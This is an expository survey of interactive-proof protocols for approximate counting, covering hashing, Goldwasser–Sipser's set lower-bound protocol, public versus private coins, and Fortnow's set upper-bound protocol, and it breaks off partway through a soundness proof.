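# Proving that a set is large or small: protocols for approximate counting with an untrusted prover

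## Interactive proofs and the size of a set

An interactive proof is an exchange of messages in which a powerful party, the prover, tries to convince a party with little computing time, the verifier, that a statement is true. The verifier does not trust the prover. It picks its questions partly at random, checks the answers, and then accepts or rejects. Computer scientists introduced the idea in 1985 and within two years had applied it to claims about the size of a set. The verifier cannot count a set that is too big to list, but it can sometimes check a prover's claim about the set's size.

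A prover may claim that a set has at least a certain number of elements or at most that number. To be convinced that a set is large, a verifier needs little more than a quick way to check whether a given item belongs to it. But Lance Fortnow's 1987 protocol for showing that a set is small requires the verifier to hold a random member of the set that the prover has not seen. Guaranteeing that an AI model gives bad outputs on very few of its possible runs means proving that the set of bad runs is small.

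As an example, let S be a set of k-bit strings, with k = 100, that has either about 2^10 elements (a thousand) or about 2^20 (a million). A rule defines S, but the verifier has no list of its elements. There are 2^100, or roughly 10^30, k-bit strings, so testing all of them at a billion per second would take about forty trillion years. Random sampling would not help either, because even the million-element version of S contains only a 2^−80 fraction of the strings. These two sizes are small to keep the arithmetic readable. In the cases that matter, the set may have 10^157 elements, too many for a list to be useful.

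### Provers, verifiers and coins

Aiello and Hastad's *Statistical Zero-Knowledge Languages Can Be Recognized in Two Rounds* defines an interactive proof as an exchange between a prover with unlimited computing power and a verifier that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps stays below some fixed power of the input's length. The exchange must satisfy two conditions. Completeness means that if the statement is true, a prover who follows the protocol gets the verifier to accept with high probability. Soundness means that if the statement is false, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever the prover does.

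Authors differ on what counts as high probability. Bun (2023), in *Lecture Notes 21*, asks for acceptance with probability at least 2/3 when the statement is true and at most 1/3 when it is false, while Aiello and Hastad allow an error of only 2^−n on inputs of length n. The choice hardly matters, since the verifier can run many copies of the protocol in parallel and take the majority verdict. Babai and Moran (1988) calculated that m copies reduce an error below 1/3 to less than 0.9428^m, so 240 copies make it less than one in a million. The verifier cannot insist on zero soundness error, however. Aiello and Hastad point out that interactive proofs could then prove nothing that an ordinary written proof could not.

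The verifier's random choices, its "coins", can be public or hidden from the prover (private). A protocol by Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson for showing that two graphs are different depends on private coins. A graph is a set of points (vertices) with some pairs joined, and two graphs are isomorphic if renaming the vertices of one turns it into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the two graphs at random, shuffles the names of its vertices, sends the result, and asks which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with unlimited computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the shuffled copy could equally well have come from either, so the prover guesses right half the time and has about a one in a million chance of answering correctly twenty times in a row. A prover who saw the coins would always know the answer, and the protocol would prove nothing.

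With public coins, the verifier shows the prover its random bits as it draws them and sends nothing else. László Babai introduced proofs of this kind in 1985, the same year that Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the private-coin version. Babai and Moran describe the verifier as King Arthur and the prover as the wizard Merlin, whose powers Arthur recognises but whom he does not trust. Goldwasser and Sipser (1986), in *Private Coins versus Public Coins in Interactive Proof Systems*, proved that the same statements have proofs of both kinds, and that the public-coin proof needs at most two more messages. A particular private-coin protocol can still fail if the prover sees its coins, as the shuffling protocol does.

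Three classes of yes-or-no problems recur in what follows.

- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have a short witness that a fast check can confirm. "Are these two graphs isomorphic?" belongs to it, with the renaming of vertices as the witness.
- coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such witnesses. "Does this logical formula have no solution?" belongs to it, because a single solution refutes the claim.
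- AM, short for Arthur–Merlin, contains the problems whose yes-answers a prover can prove in a constant number of messages with public coins. "Are these two graphs not isomorphic?" belongs to it, although nobody knows whether it belongs to NP.

Babai and Moran showed that any AM protocol with a constant number of messages can be reduced to two messages. The verifier sends random bits, the prover sends one reply, and the verifier decides whether to accept using a polynomial-time check with no further randomness.

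### Why the claim must leave a gap

Protocols with a handful of messages do not let a verifier distinguish a set S of 1,048,576 elements from one of 1,048,575. Babai and Moran warn that verifying an exact bound may be #P-hard, meaning as hard as counting exactly how many witnesses an NP problem has. Researchers believe this is far harder than finding one witness. An exact count does have an interactive proof, but the number of messages grows with the length of the input. Sudan and Oshman (2009), in *Lecture 15*, sketch the start of this proof, which uses a matrix quantity called the permanent.

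The short protocols also have trouble distinguishing sets of nearly equal size, because the verifier runs a random test whose chance of passing changes gradually with the size of the set. For sets of 2^20 and 2^20 − 1 elements, the chances would differ by about one part in a million, so the verifier would need on the order of a trillion repetitions to tell the sets apart.

The claim comes with a gap, which is the factor between the size at which the verifier must accept and the size at which it must reject. For the claim that S is large, the verifier must accept at size 2^20 and reject at size 2^10. For the claim that S is small, it must accept at 2^10 and reject at 2^20. The gap is 2^10, or 1,024, in both cases. Between the two sizes, the verifier may either accept or reject. Bun uses a gap of 2. Sudan and Oshman start from a gap of 10n² for strings of length n, which is 100,000 when n =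 100. Babai and Moran reduce the gap to 1 + ε for any fixed ε above zero.

These differences are smaller than they look, because a narrow gap is easy to widen. Let S^t be the set of all t-tuples of members of S, that is, all ordered lists of t members with repeats allowed. Then

|S^t| = |S|^t,

where the bars mean "number of elements". If S has either N or 2N elements, S^t has either N^t or 2^t · N^t, and a gap of 2 has become a gap of 2^t. A set with two or four members gives exactly the sizes of the running example when t = 10, since 2^10 and 4^10 = 2^20 are the numbers of ten-tuples. Goldreich (2023), in *On coarse and fine approximate counting of t-cliques*, states the same fact in reverse: an estimate of the tuple count that is right within a factor F gives an estimate of the original count that is right within the t-th root of F. An answer that could be off by a factor of 1,024 on ten-tuples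 is off by at most 2 on S.

The graph problem produces a gap of 2. Take two graphs on the same n vertices, neither of which has a symmetry (a renaming of the vertices, other than the trivial one, that leaves the graph unchanged). The set of all graphs on those vertices that are isomorphic to one or the other has n! members if the two graphs are isomorphic and 2 · n! if they are not. For n = 100 both sizes are near 10^158, and telling them apart determines whether the graphs are isomorphic. Graphs with symmetries have fewer distinct copies, but counting pairs of a copy and one of its symmetries, including the trivial one, restores the two totals. Counting ten-tuples of members instead of single members widens the gap from 2 to 1,024.

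Widening the gap takes more work, because a tuple of t members is t times as long as a single member and requires t membership checks. Increasing a 1 percent gap to a factor of 1,024 takes tuples of 697 members, which a computer handles easily. A gap of a single element in a set of 10^157 would need tuples with more entries than anyone could write down. This is why Babai and Moran let ε shrink as inputs grow, but no faster than a polynomial rate.

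### Hashing a set into cells

The verifier still needs a random test that a set of a thousand strings and a set of a million pass at different rates, and it must run the test without examining either set as a whole. It can use a hash function, here a random function h from k-bit strings to b-bit values, with b much smaller than k. One b-bit value serves as the target, and the strings that h maps to it form a cell. Every other value has its own cell too, so h divides all 2^k strings among 2^b cells.

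A function chosen with complete randomness would take 2^k entries to write down. Fortunately the verifier needs far less. Under the definition in the Indian Institute of Science's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a set of lecture slides, a family of hash functions is pairwise independent if, for any two different strings x and x′ and any two values y and y′,

Pr[h(x) = y and h(x′) = y′] = 2^−2b,

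where the probability is over the random choice of h. Each string lands on a uniformly random value, and where one string lands carries no information about where any other single string lands. Three or more strings may still be related.

A random matrix of bits gives a suitable hash function. Let H be a matrix with k rows and b columns whose entries are independent fair coin tosses, and let h(x) = xH, with arithmetic modulo 2. Computing h(x) means adding the rows of H at the positions where x has a 1. If H has the rows 10, 11 and 01, then the string 101 selects 10 and 01 and hashes to 11, while 110 selects 10 and 11 and hashes to 01. The string 001 also hashes to 01, so 110 and 001 share a cell. Araujo and Neves (2020), in *The circulant hash revisited*, trace hashing by such matrices to Carter and Wegman.

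Two different strings differ in at least one position, and the row of H at that position is included in only one of their sums. That row is uniformly random and independent of the other rows, so the strings collide with probability exactly 2^−b. The only problem is the all-zero string, which picks out no rows and so always hashes to zero. Aiello and Hastad avoid this by choosing the target at random as well. Any two different strings then both fall in the target's cell with probability 2^−2b, as pairwise independence requires. For k = 100 and b = 15, the matrix takes 1,500 bits to send. The lecture slides give a family that needs only 200 bits, h(x) = ax + c over a finite field, with the output truncated to b bits.

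Each member of S lands in the target's cell with probability 2^−b, and expectations add, so the expected number of members in the cell is |S|/2^b. Setting b = 15, halfway between the exponents 10 and 20, gives 32,768 cells. The target's cell then holds 32 members on average if S has 2^20 members, and 1/32 if S has 2^10. The choice of b matters because with b = 5 even the small set averages 32 members in the cell, and with b = 25 even the large set averages 1/32.

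The small set has a thousand members scattered over more than thirty thousand cells. The chance that at least one of them lands in a particular cell is at most the sum of their separate chances, which is 1/32, so the cell is empty with probability at least 31/32.

For the large set, an average of 32 members per cell does not by itself guarantee that a given cell is occupied, because h could throw all million members into one cell and leave the rest empty. Pairwise independence makes such clumping rare. The variance of a cell's count, which measures its spread around the average, depends only on how members behave two at a time. A pairwise-independent hash therefore gives the same variance as full independence, here just under 32. Chebyshev's inequality bounds the chance of straying a distance d from the average by the variance divided by d², so the chance of an empty cell is below 32/32²,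 or 1/32. Full independence would lower that chance to about 10^−14, but the verifier could not write down such a function, so the protocol uses the weaker guarantee and reduces the error by repetition.

### What the verifier holds

Hashing has reduced the question of whether S has a thousand or a million members to whether one cell contains a member of S. The verifier cannot search the cell, which contains about 2^85 strings, nearly all of them outside S, but the prover can. The prover can show the verifier any member it finds there, but it has nothing to show if the cell is empty, so a prover who reports finding nothing may be hiding a member. The claims the verifier can check therefore depend on what it has besides the hash function.

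The verifier may have a membership test, a fast way to check that a given string belongs to S, possibly using a short witness from the prover. For the set of relabelled graphs, the witness is the relabelling that maps the given graph back to one of the two originals. Goldwasser and Sipser's set lower-bound protocol uses a membership test to let a prover show that a set is large.

The verifier may instead have a secret random member of S, an element drawn uniformly from S that the prover has not seen. Fortnow's set upper-bound protocol, which lets a prover show that a set is small, relies on one. Aiello and Hastad stress that the prover must know nothing about this element except that it lies in the set. Both resources extend to tuples, since t membership checks test membership in S^t, and t independent secret members of S form a secret random member of S^t.

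A membership test does not in general give the verifier a secret random member. In the running example, the verifier could test random strings until one passed, but with a million members among 2^100 strings, this would take about 2^80 attempts on average. For some sets, the verifier can generate a random member directly. For example, shuffling the vertex names of a graph gives a uniformly random member of the set of its relabelled copies, which the verifier can keep private. Where no such generator exists, the verifier could ask the prover for a random member, but that member would not be secret.

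## 1983 to 1986: proving that a set is large

In 1983, two years before anyone defined interactive proofs, Michael Sipser and Larry Stockmeyer used random hash functions to estimate the sizes of sets. They asked how well a computer could do this with a helper that always answered certain hard questions correctly. In 1986 Goldwasser and Sipser replaced the helper with a prover who might lie, and the method still worked for showing that a set is large.

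### Counting with a trusted helper

Sipser's result is known as the Coding Lemma. Jeřábek (2008), in *Approximate counting by hashing in bounded arithmetic*, explains it in terms of hash functions that separate the members of a set S. A hash function separates a member x of S if it maps no other member of S to the same value as x.

Suppose S has 2^10 members and the hash values are 11 bits long, so there are 2^11 possible values. Under a random hash function, a given member x collides with any particular other member with probability 2^−11. There are fewer than 2^10 other members, so the function fails to separate x from the rest of S with probability below 1/2. Eleven independent functions all fail on x with probability below 2^−11. The expected number of members that none of the functions separates is therefore below 2^10 × 2^−11 = 1/2. So with probability above 1/2, each member of S is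 separated from the rest by at least one of the eleven functions.

No eleven functions can separate every member of a set of 2^20 members. The members that one function separates all have different values under it, so there are at most 2,048 of them, and eleven functions separate at most 22,528. A list of eleven matrices that separate every member of S, 12,100 bits in all, is therefore a certificate that S is small.

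The certificate is hard to check. A doubter can refute a bad one with twelve members of S: some x and, for each of the eleven functions, another member that collides with x. But nobody knows a short way to prove that a good certificate has no such refutation. The claim that the matrices separate every member is a coNP claim, and Sipser's method needs a helper that can decide whether it is true.

The certificate is also somewhat coarse. Jeřábek's general version distinguishes a set of s members from one of about 4s · log₂ s members. Applying the method to tuples of members makes it more precise. Nine-tuples are enough to distinguish 1,024 members from 2,048. Distinguishing s members from (1 + ε)s requires tuples of length roughly proportional to 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors.

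Stockmeyer (1983), in *The Complexity of Approximate Counting*, built on Sipser's ideas to estimate the size of a set directly. He used an NP oracle, an imaginary device that answers any NP question instantly and correctly. Whether the target's cell contains a member of S is an NP question, because any member in the cell is a short witness for yes. Arnon and Rothblum (2021), in *On Prover-Efficient Public-Coin Emulation of Interactive Proofs*, use a procedure modelled on Stockmeyer's. It draws a random hash function and target with b = 1, asks whether the cell contains a member of S, and repeats with b = 2, 3 and so on until the answer is no. If it stops at b, S has around 2^b members.

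In the running example, the first empty cell appears at some b from 16 to 25 for a set of 2^20 members, and at some b from 6 to 15 for a set of 2^10 members, each with probability above 0.9. These ranges do not overlap, so one pass through the procedure usually distinguishes the two sets. As before, using tuples makes the estimate more precise.

*Beyond NP* (Fortnow, 2005), a survey of Stockmeyer's work, states the result in full. For any function that counts the witnesses of an NP problem and any polynomial p, a polynomial-time algorithm with random bits and an NP oracle can, with high probability, estimate the count within a factor of 1 + 1/p(n) on inputs of length n. A polynomial-time algorithm without random bits can do the same with a stronger oracle that answers questions of the form "is there a y such that for every z some quick check passes?" Sipser's certificate fits this form, since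 the question is whether there are eleven matrices such that every member of S is separated.

Stockmeyer could not simply drop the oracle. He observed that an algorithm that estimates the number of solutions to a logical formula within any fixed factor can tell zero solutions from one, and so decides whether the formula has a solution. Requiring any nonzero count to be large does not help. *Stockmeyer's approximate counting method* (2009), a post on Richard Lipton's blog, argues that one can easily construct NP-hard problems (problems at least as hard as everything in NP) that have either no solutions or a great many. Estimating the number of solutions within a factor of 2 without an oracle would then imply P = NP, meaning that every problem with quickly checkable answers can also be solved quickly.

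With an oracle, showing that a set is small is as easy as showing that it is large. The verifier sets b = 15 and asks the oracle once whether the target's cell is occupied. A yes is strong evidence that the set has 2^20 members, and a no is strong evidence that it has 2^10. The oracle is equally reliable in both cases.

An untrusted prover can back up the answer "occupied" by showing the member of S it found, but it can't back up "empty". A prover who wants S to look small could answer "empty" every time, so the verifier can rely only on "occupied".

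### The set lower-bound protocol

Goldwasser and Sipser turned this one-sided evidence into a protocol. Aiello and Hastad give a version that uses the matrix hash from the previous section. It works as follows on the running example.

1. The verifier draws a random matrix H with 100 rows and 15 columns and a random 15-bit target z, and sends both to the prover.
2. The prover replies with a 100-bit string c, along with a witness if the membership test needs one.
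3. The verifier accepts if c belongs to S and cH = z.

Aiello and Hastad prove that if the prover plays as well as possible, then

1 − 2^b/|S| ≤ Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ |S|/2^b.

The lower bound gives completeness and the upper bound gives soundness.

The upper bound is the easier of the two. The verifier can accept only if some member of S lies in the target's cell. Each member lies there with probability 2^−b, so the verifier accepts with probability at most |S|/2^b, regardless of how the members are distributed across cells or what strategy the prover uses.

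The lower bound comes from Chebyshev's inequality, as it did for the million-element set. Let X be the number of members of S in the target's cell, which averages |S| · 2^−b. Pairwise independence makes its variance the sum of the members' separate variances:

Var(X) = |S| · (2^−b − 2^−2b).

An empty cell leaves X short of its average by the whole average, so the chance of one is at most the variance divided by the square of the average:

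Pr[X = 0] ≤ |S| · (2^−b − 2^−2b) / (|S| · 2^−b)² = (2^b − 1)/|S| < 2^b/|S|.

Whenever the cell is not empty, a prover with unlimited computing power can find a member in it, and the verifier accepts.

With b = 15, a set of 2^20 members passes with probability at least 0.969 and a set of 2^10 members with probability at most 0.031. If the verifier runs the protocol eleven times with fresh coins and takes the majority result, it is wrong only if six or more runs go wrong. The chance of that is at most 462/32^6, less than one in two million, for both kinds of error. The eleven runs use about 2.2 kilobytes of messages and eleven membership tests.

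The bounds say nothing useful about sets near the middle of the gap. At 2^15 members they are 0 and 1. A gap of only 2 still leaves some room, however. UIC's *Lecture 20* (2025), from a course at the University of Illinois Chicago, replaces Chebyshev's inequality with inclusion–exclusion: the chance that at least one member lands in the cell is at least the sum of the individual chances minus the sum of the chances for pairs. Writing p for |S|/2^b, this gives

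p − p²/2 ≤ Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ p.

A set that is half as large as the number of cells passes with probability at least 0.375, while a set half that size passes with probability at most 0.25. The verifier can tell the two cases apart by running the protocol many times and measuring how often the set passes. Hoeffding's inequality shows that 1,769 runs make the chance of error less than one in a million. Using ten-tuples takes fewer membership tests, only 110 over eleven runs.

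### Why the verifier can show its coins

The prover sees all the verifier's random bits, because it has to know which cell the verifier chose before it can look for a member of S there. Seeing them does not help a prover cheat, because the verifier is protected by the chance that the cell is empty. S, H and z determine whether the cell is empty before the prover moves, so even a prover with unlimited computing power cannot put a member of S there.

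The graph-shuffling protocol of the previous section, by contrast, protects the verifier by hiding from the prover which graph the verifier shuffled. Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016) sum up the difference by saying that a verifier can rely on random questions that hide nothing instead of clever questions that hide secrets.

The verifier must still draw the coins that determine H and z after S has been fixed, and the prover must not be able to predict them. If the prover could choose z, it could hash a single member of S and name the result as the target, so it would pass even if S had only one member. If it learned H and z before S was settled and could influence what went into S, it could plant a member in the right cell. As long as the coins are drawn after S is fixed and can't be predicted, they can be public. A third party who trusts that they were random can then check the result later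 from the messages, without having taken part.

The membership test does not have to be a simple computation either. Sudan and Oshman let the verifier check membership in S through a further public-coin exchange. Arnon and Rothblum similarly describe the set lower-bound protocol as reducing a claim about the size of S to the prover's claim that a single string is in S. If the size claim is true, the string can be in S, but if it is far too high, the string is almost certainly not in S, whatever the prover does. The verifier can then test the string's membership in whatever way suits S, including by another set lower-bound protocol.

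### Two proofs that graphs are different

Graph non-isomorphism illustrates the difference between private and public coins. For example, a path joins four vertices in a line, while a star joins one vertex to each of the other three. Both graphs have three edges. In the private-coin shuffling protocol, the prover can tell a shuffled path from a shuffled star by looking for a vertex with three neighbours.

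For a public-coin protocol, the prover needs a set that is larger when the graphs are not isomorphic. The set of all relabelled copies of either graph does not reliably have this property, because a non-isomorphic pair can have fewer copies than an isomorphic pair. The path has 12 distinct relabelled copies and the star has 4, for a total of 16, while two isomorphic paths have 12. But a star and a triangle with one isolated vertex, which are not isomorphic, have 4 copies each, for a total of 8.

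Symmetries cause the problem. The remedy, as before, is to count pairs, so let *S* be the set of pairs made up of a copy of either graph and a symmetry of that copy. A graph on *n* vertices has *n*! relabellings, and two of them produce the same copy exactly when they differ by a symmetry. A graph with *a* symmetries (including the trivial one) therefore has *n*!/*a* distinct copies, each with *a* symmetries, so it contributes exactly *n*! pairs to *S*. The path contributes 12 · 2 = 24 pairs, and the star contributes 4 · 6 = 24. For two graphs on four vertices, *S* therefore has 24 elements if they are isomorphic and 48 if they are not.

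UIC uses this set but requires the symmetry to be non-trivial. This must be a slip, because two graphs with only the trivial symmetry would then give an empty set, whether or not they were isomorphic.

The prover now claims that S has 2 · n! members. The verifier sends a random hash function and target. The prover looks for a pair in S that hashes to the target and sends it, together with a relabelling that turns one of the two original graphs into the copy. The verifier checks that the pair hashes to the target, that the symmetry leaves the copy unchanged, and that the relabelling is correct.

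For two graphs on 100 vertices, n! is about 2^524.8. The set S^10, which consists of ten-tuples of pairs from S, has about 2^5257.7 members if the graphs are not isomorphic and about 2^5247.7 if they are. A hash function with 5,253-bit values has 2^5253 possible values, a number between these two sizes. With this hash function, the verifier accepts with probability at least 0.96 if the graphs are not isomorphic and at most 0.025 if they are.

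The messages are longer than in the running example. A graph on 100 vertices takes 4,950 bits and a symmetry about 700, so a ten-tuple takes about 56,500 bits. A random matrix for strings of that length would be 37 megabytes. The hash family h(x) = ax + c from the previous section can be used instead and takes 113,000 bits, or about 14 kilobytes.

### Turning private coins into public ones

The graph protocol replaces a secret question with a claim about the number of possible questions. Goldwasser and Sipser showed that the same idea works for every private-coin proof. The simplest case has two messages. The verifier tosses coins to get a string R, computes a question from R and sends it. The prover answers, and the verifier decides whether to accept based on R and the answer.

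Goldreich and Leshkowitz (2016), in *On Emulating Interactive Proofs with Public Coins*, describe the conversion as a change in what the prover has to show. In the public-coin proof, the prover shows that a set is large, namely that most of the verifier's coin strings would have led to acceptance, whereas in the original proof it answers one random question well enough for the verifier to accept.

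Suppose the verifier tosses 1,000 coins. If the statement is true, an honest prover gets the verifier to accept on all 2^1000 coin strings. If it is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept on more than 2^980 of them, an error probability of at most 2^−20. Suppose also that when the statement is true, there are N possible questions, where N is a power of two for convenience, and each question comes from exactly 2^1000/N coin strings. The assumption that these numbers are equal is dropped later. The public-coin protocol runs two lower-bound protocols, one inside the other.

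1. The prover states N.
2. The verifier sends a random hash function and target for questions, with N/32 cells. The prover replies with a question in the target's cell and an answer to it.
3. The verifier sends a random hash function and target for coin strings, with 2^1000/(32N) cells. The prover replies with a coin string R in that cell.
4. The verifier accepts if both hash values are right, R produces the question the prover sent, and the original verifier with coins R would accept the answer.

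If the statement is true, there are on average 32 questions per cell and, for the chosen question, 32 coin strings per cell. By the lower bound above, each of the two searches fails with probability at most 1/32, so the verifier accepts with probability at least 15/16.

Suppose the statement is false, and call a question heavy if some answer to it is acceptable for at least 2^990/N coin strings. Different questions come from different coin strings, and the accepting coin strings total at most 2^980 across all questions, so at most N/2^10 questions are heavy. The chance that one of them lands in the target's cell of questions is at most 1/32. If none does, the prover must send a question that is not heavy. Every answer to that question is acceptable for fewer than 2^990/N coin strings, so the chance that the target's cell of coin strings contains one of them is below 1/32. The verifier therefore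 accepts a false statement with probability at most 1/16.

This works because the total number of accepting coin strings is the number of questions times the number of accepting coin strings per question. A prover that overstates the total by a factor of 2^20 must overstate at least one of the two counts by a factor of at least 2^10, and the corresponding hash test will probably catch it.

For example, suppose the shuffling protocol is run twenty times in parallel on two 100-vertex graphs without symmetries. If the graphs are not isomorphic, there are (2 · 100!)^20 possible questions, each produced by a single coin string. If they are isomorphic, there are only (100!)^20 questions, and any given answer to one of them is correct for only one coin string. A cheating prover therefore has to lie only about the number of questions, so the second hash is unnecessary and the conversion reduces to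 the counting argument of the previous subsection.

In the original proof, the verifier had to hide R so that the prover could not tailor its answer to it. In the public-coin proof, the prover supplies R. This is safe because the prover must commit to a question and an answer before the verifier announces which cell R must come from. The exchange takes five messages, and Babai and Moran's theorem shortens it to two.

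#### When questions are not equally likely

In most private-coin proofs, some questions come from many more accepting coin strings than others, so no single pair of counts describes them all. Goldwasser and Sipser group the questions into clusters, within which the numbers of accepting coin strings per question differ by at most a factor of 2. With 1,000 coins there are about 1,000 clusters, so the heaviest cluster, the one with the most accepting coin strings, contains at least about a thousandth of the total. The prover states the size of every cluster, and the protocol continues with the heaviest.

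This makes cheating easier, as Goldreich and Leshkowitz explain. Suppose that all the accepting coin strings are in one cluster. The prover can claim that every other cluster is almost as heavy, and the verifier will never test those claims because it only checks the cluster that seems heaviest. The prover can inflate the total this way by a factor of about 1,000, and in a proof with several rounds it can do so in every round. For a proof with r rounds and n coins, the original conversion therefore needs true statements to start with more accepting coin strings than false ones by a factor on the order of n^r. For n = 1,000 and r = 3, this is about a billion.

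Goldreich and Leshkowitz instead have the verifier choose a cluster at random, with probability proportional to the weight the prover claims for it. A prover that invents weight in other clusters then risks having the verifier choose one of them. They prove that each round loses only a constant factor, however many coins the verifier tosses, and that this particular conversion must lose some constant factor in each round.

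Theorists use the conversion to prove general facts about interactive proofs, because public-coin proofs are easier to manipulate than private-coin ones. Goldreich and Leshkowitz list three results that depend on this step: the number of rounds can be halved, verifiers can be made to accept true statements with certainty, and, if one-way functions exist, every interactive proof has a zero-knowledge version (one that reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement). Nobody has found a direct proof of any of these results for private-coin protocols.

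### What the conversion costs the honest prover

In the private-coin graph protocol, the honest prover needs only a way to test whether two graphs are isomorphic. In the public-coin version for 100 vertices, the prover has to find a ten-tuple in S^10 that hashes to a specific 5,253-bit value, and a random one does so with probability 2^−5253.

Arnon and Rothblum write that a straightforward implementation of Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion takes the prover exponential time. An honest prover with an NP oracle could carry out the conversion. They credit Haitner, Mahmoody and Xiao with a 2010 conversion in which both parties run in polynomial time if the prover has such an oracle.

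Converting a proof to public coins can make the honest prover exponentially slow. This does not matter in the classical theory, where the prover has unlimited computing power, but it makes the result useless in practice for doubly-efficient proofs, a line of work that began in 2008. In these proofs, the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier runs much faster, ideally in time close to the length of the input, so the verifier can delegate computations it could do itself. Soundness must still hold against a cheating prover with unlimited power.

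Vadhan had shown in 2000 that if one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs), no "black-box" method can convert every private-coin proof into a public-coin one and keep the prover's running time within a polynomial factor. In a black-box method, the new prover and verifier use the old ones only by running them. The honest prover in his example was inefficient, so a method that worked just for doubly-efficient proofs remained possible. Arnon and Rothblum ruled that out too, in a paper first released in 2019 and revised in 2021.

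Their counterexample uses three circuits, X0, X1 and I. X0 and X1 either have no outputs in common or produce exactly the same distribution of outputs, and the prover has to show that they have none in common. Circuit I quickly checks whether a given string is an output of X1. The private-coin proof resembles the graph protocol. The verifier secretly picks X0 or X1, runs it on a random input and sends the output. The prover runs I on that string and says which circuit produced it.

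In a public-coin version, the verifier sends only random bits, so the prover never receives an output of X0 or X1 that it did not compute itself. It cannot find other outputs by chance, because the outputs are so much longer than the inputs that nearly all strings are outputs of neither circuit. The prover therefore queries I only on strings whose answer it already knows, and it could do just as well without I. This would give a fast way to tell the two cases apart using X0 and X1 alone. Arnon and Rothblum construct the circuits from one-way functions so that no such way exists, and the contradiction rules out the conversion.

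The impossibility result also covers "arguments", which are proofs that are sound only against cheating provers with limited computing power. It holds even if the new prover has an oracle that inverts the verifier's computation. It does not apply to methods that use the internal details of the original protocol. Arnon and Rothblum concede that the example is arguably contrived.

#### When the prover can stay fast

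Conversely, Arnon and Rothblum prove as their main theorem that if one-way functions of a certain technical kind do not exist, then every doubly-efficient private-coin proof with a small enough soundness error has a doubly-efficient public-coin version with the same number of rounds, up to a constant. A similar result holds for constant-round proofs even if the original honest prover is slow.

The link to one-way functions comes from the prover's task in the lower-bound protocol. Given a hash function h and a target, the prover must find coins for which the original verifier's question hashes to the target. This means inverting an easily computed function, which takes h and a coin string R and returns h together with the hash of the resulting question. If one-way functions don't exist, the prover can invert this function on typical inputs, and the random hash makes the target look typical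 as long as there are not too many cells.

It matters which suitable coin string the inverter returns, because the next step depends on which question comes up. If the inverter always returned the alphabetically first string that works, some questions would come up far too often, and the prover might be unable to carry out the second search, for coin strings that lead to the chosen question. Arnon and Rothblum therefore use an inverter that returns a random solution, and they change the conversion so that it picks questions with nearly their original probabilities.

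Most cryptography depends on one-way functions, and few researchers doubt that they exist. A general-purpose conversion that keeps the prover fast is therefore unlikely, but a conversion may still work for particular protocols. Arnon and Rothblum give one that uses no hashing. It requires that the honest prover can count, at least approximately, how many of the verifier's coin strings are consistent with any partial transcript of the original proof.

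The prover and verifier then build a transcript one bit at a time. Suppose the prover has claimed that N coin strings are consistent with the transcript so far. It now claims that N₀ of them are consistent with a next bit of 0 and N₁ with a next bit of 1. The verifier checks that N₀ + N₁ = N, then sets the next bit to 0 with probability N₀/N and to 1 with probability N₁/N. The count for that bit becomes the new claim. At the end the transcript includes the original verifier's complete coin string, so the final claim must be 1, and the verifier checks that the original verifier would have accepted.

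A cheating prover can state false numbers at every step, but this does not help it. Let A be the number of consistent coin strings that can still lead to acceptance, and let A₀ and A₁ be the numbers after a next bit of 0 and 1. Suppose that after the next bit the prover's chance of success is at most A₀/N₀ or A₁/N₁. Its chance before the bit is then at most

(N₀/N) · (A₀/N₀) + (N₁/N) · (A₁/N₁) = (A₀ + A₁)/N = A/N.

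The false numbers N₀ and N₁ cancel out. Repeating this argument back to the beginning, where N is the total number of coin strings, shows that the prover's chance of success is at most the fraction of coin strings that can lead to acceptance. That fraction is the soundness error of the original proof, so the conversion doesn't increase the error.

If the prover can only approximate the counts within a factor of 1 + ε, the verifier has to relax its check, and each bit can increase the error by a factor of 1 + 3ε. For a transcript of 2,000 bits and ε = 1/60,000, the total increase is about 10 percent. The main drawback is that the protocol needs one round for every bit of the original transcript.

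Arnon and Rothblum apply this to a 2013 private-coin proof by Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson about bipartite graphs, whose vertices split into two groups with every edge running between the groups. The verifier reads only a small part of the graph and has to distinguish a bipartite graph from one that is both far from bipartite and well-mixing, meaning that a random walk on it soon spreads over the whole graph. The number of coins it tosses is proportional to the logarithm of the graph's size, so the prover can list every possible coin string in polynomial time and count exactly. This gives a public-coin proof with a fast prover, which previously existed only for graphs extremely far from bipartite. Goldwasser and Sipser's conversion would not have worked here because it loses so much soundness that the verifier would first have to repeat the original proof many times, and would then toss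 too many coins for the prover to list.

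## 1987: proving that a set is small with a secret member

When the target's cell is empty, the prover has no member to show the verifier as evidence. Fortnow's *The Complexity of Perfect Zero-Knowledge* (1987) avoids this problem by having the verifier choose a secret random member s of the set S and use the hash of s as the target. The cell then contains s however large or small S is, and the number of other members in the cell depends on the size of S. Fortnow, then a student of Sipser's at MIT, wrote that to his knowledge nobody had previously used an interactive protocol to show that a set is small.

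### The set upper-bound protocol

On the running example, where S has either 2^10 or 2^20 members and the prover claims the smaller number, the protocol works as follows.

1. The verifier draws a random matrix H with 100 rows and 15 columns, computes z = sH, and sends H and z to the prover.
2. The prover replies with a 100-bit string a.
3. The verifier accepts if a = s.

The 15 bits of z are a hint about s. If the set has a thousand members, 10 bits are enough to give each one its own label, so a 15-bit hint usually identifies s, and a prover with unlimited computing power can find it. If the set has a million members, labelling them takes 20 bits, so about 32 other members fit the hint as well as s does, and the prover has to guess.

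The small matrix from the first section, with rows 10, 11 and 01, shows this on three-bit strings. It maps 101 to 11 and both 110 and 001 to 01. If S contains only 101 and 110, the prover can always name s. If S also contains 001, and s is 110 or 001, the verifier sends the hint 01 and the prover is right half the time.

The protocol needs no membership test for S, because the verifier only compares the prover's reply with a string it already holds. The verifier's coins must be private, because a prover who saw them could repeat the draw of s.

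### Two proofs that the protocol is sound

Aiello and Hastad prove that if the prover plays as well as possible, then

1 − (|S| − 1)/2^b ≤ Pr[verifier accepts] ≤ (3 + √5) · 2^b/(|S| − 1).

For the lower bound, fix s. Each of the other |S| − 1 members lands in the same cell as s with probability 2^−b, so the chance that at least one does is at most (|S| − 1)/2^b. If none does, the prover can name s.

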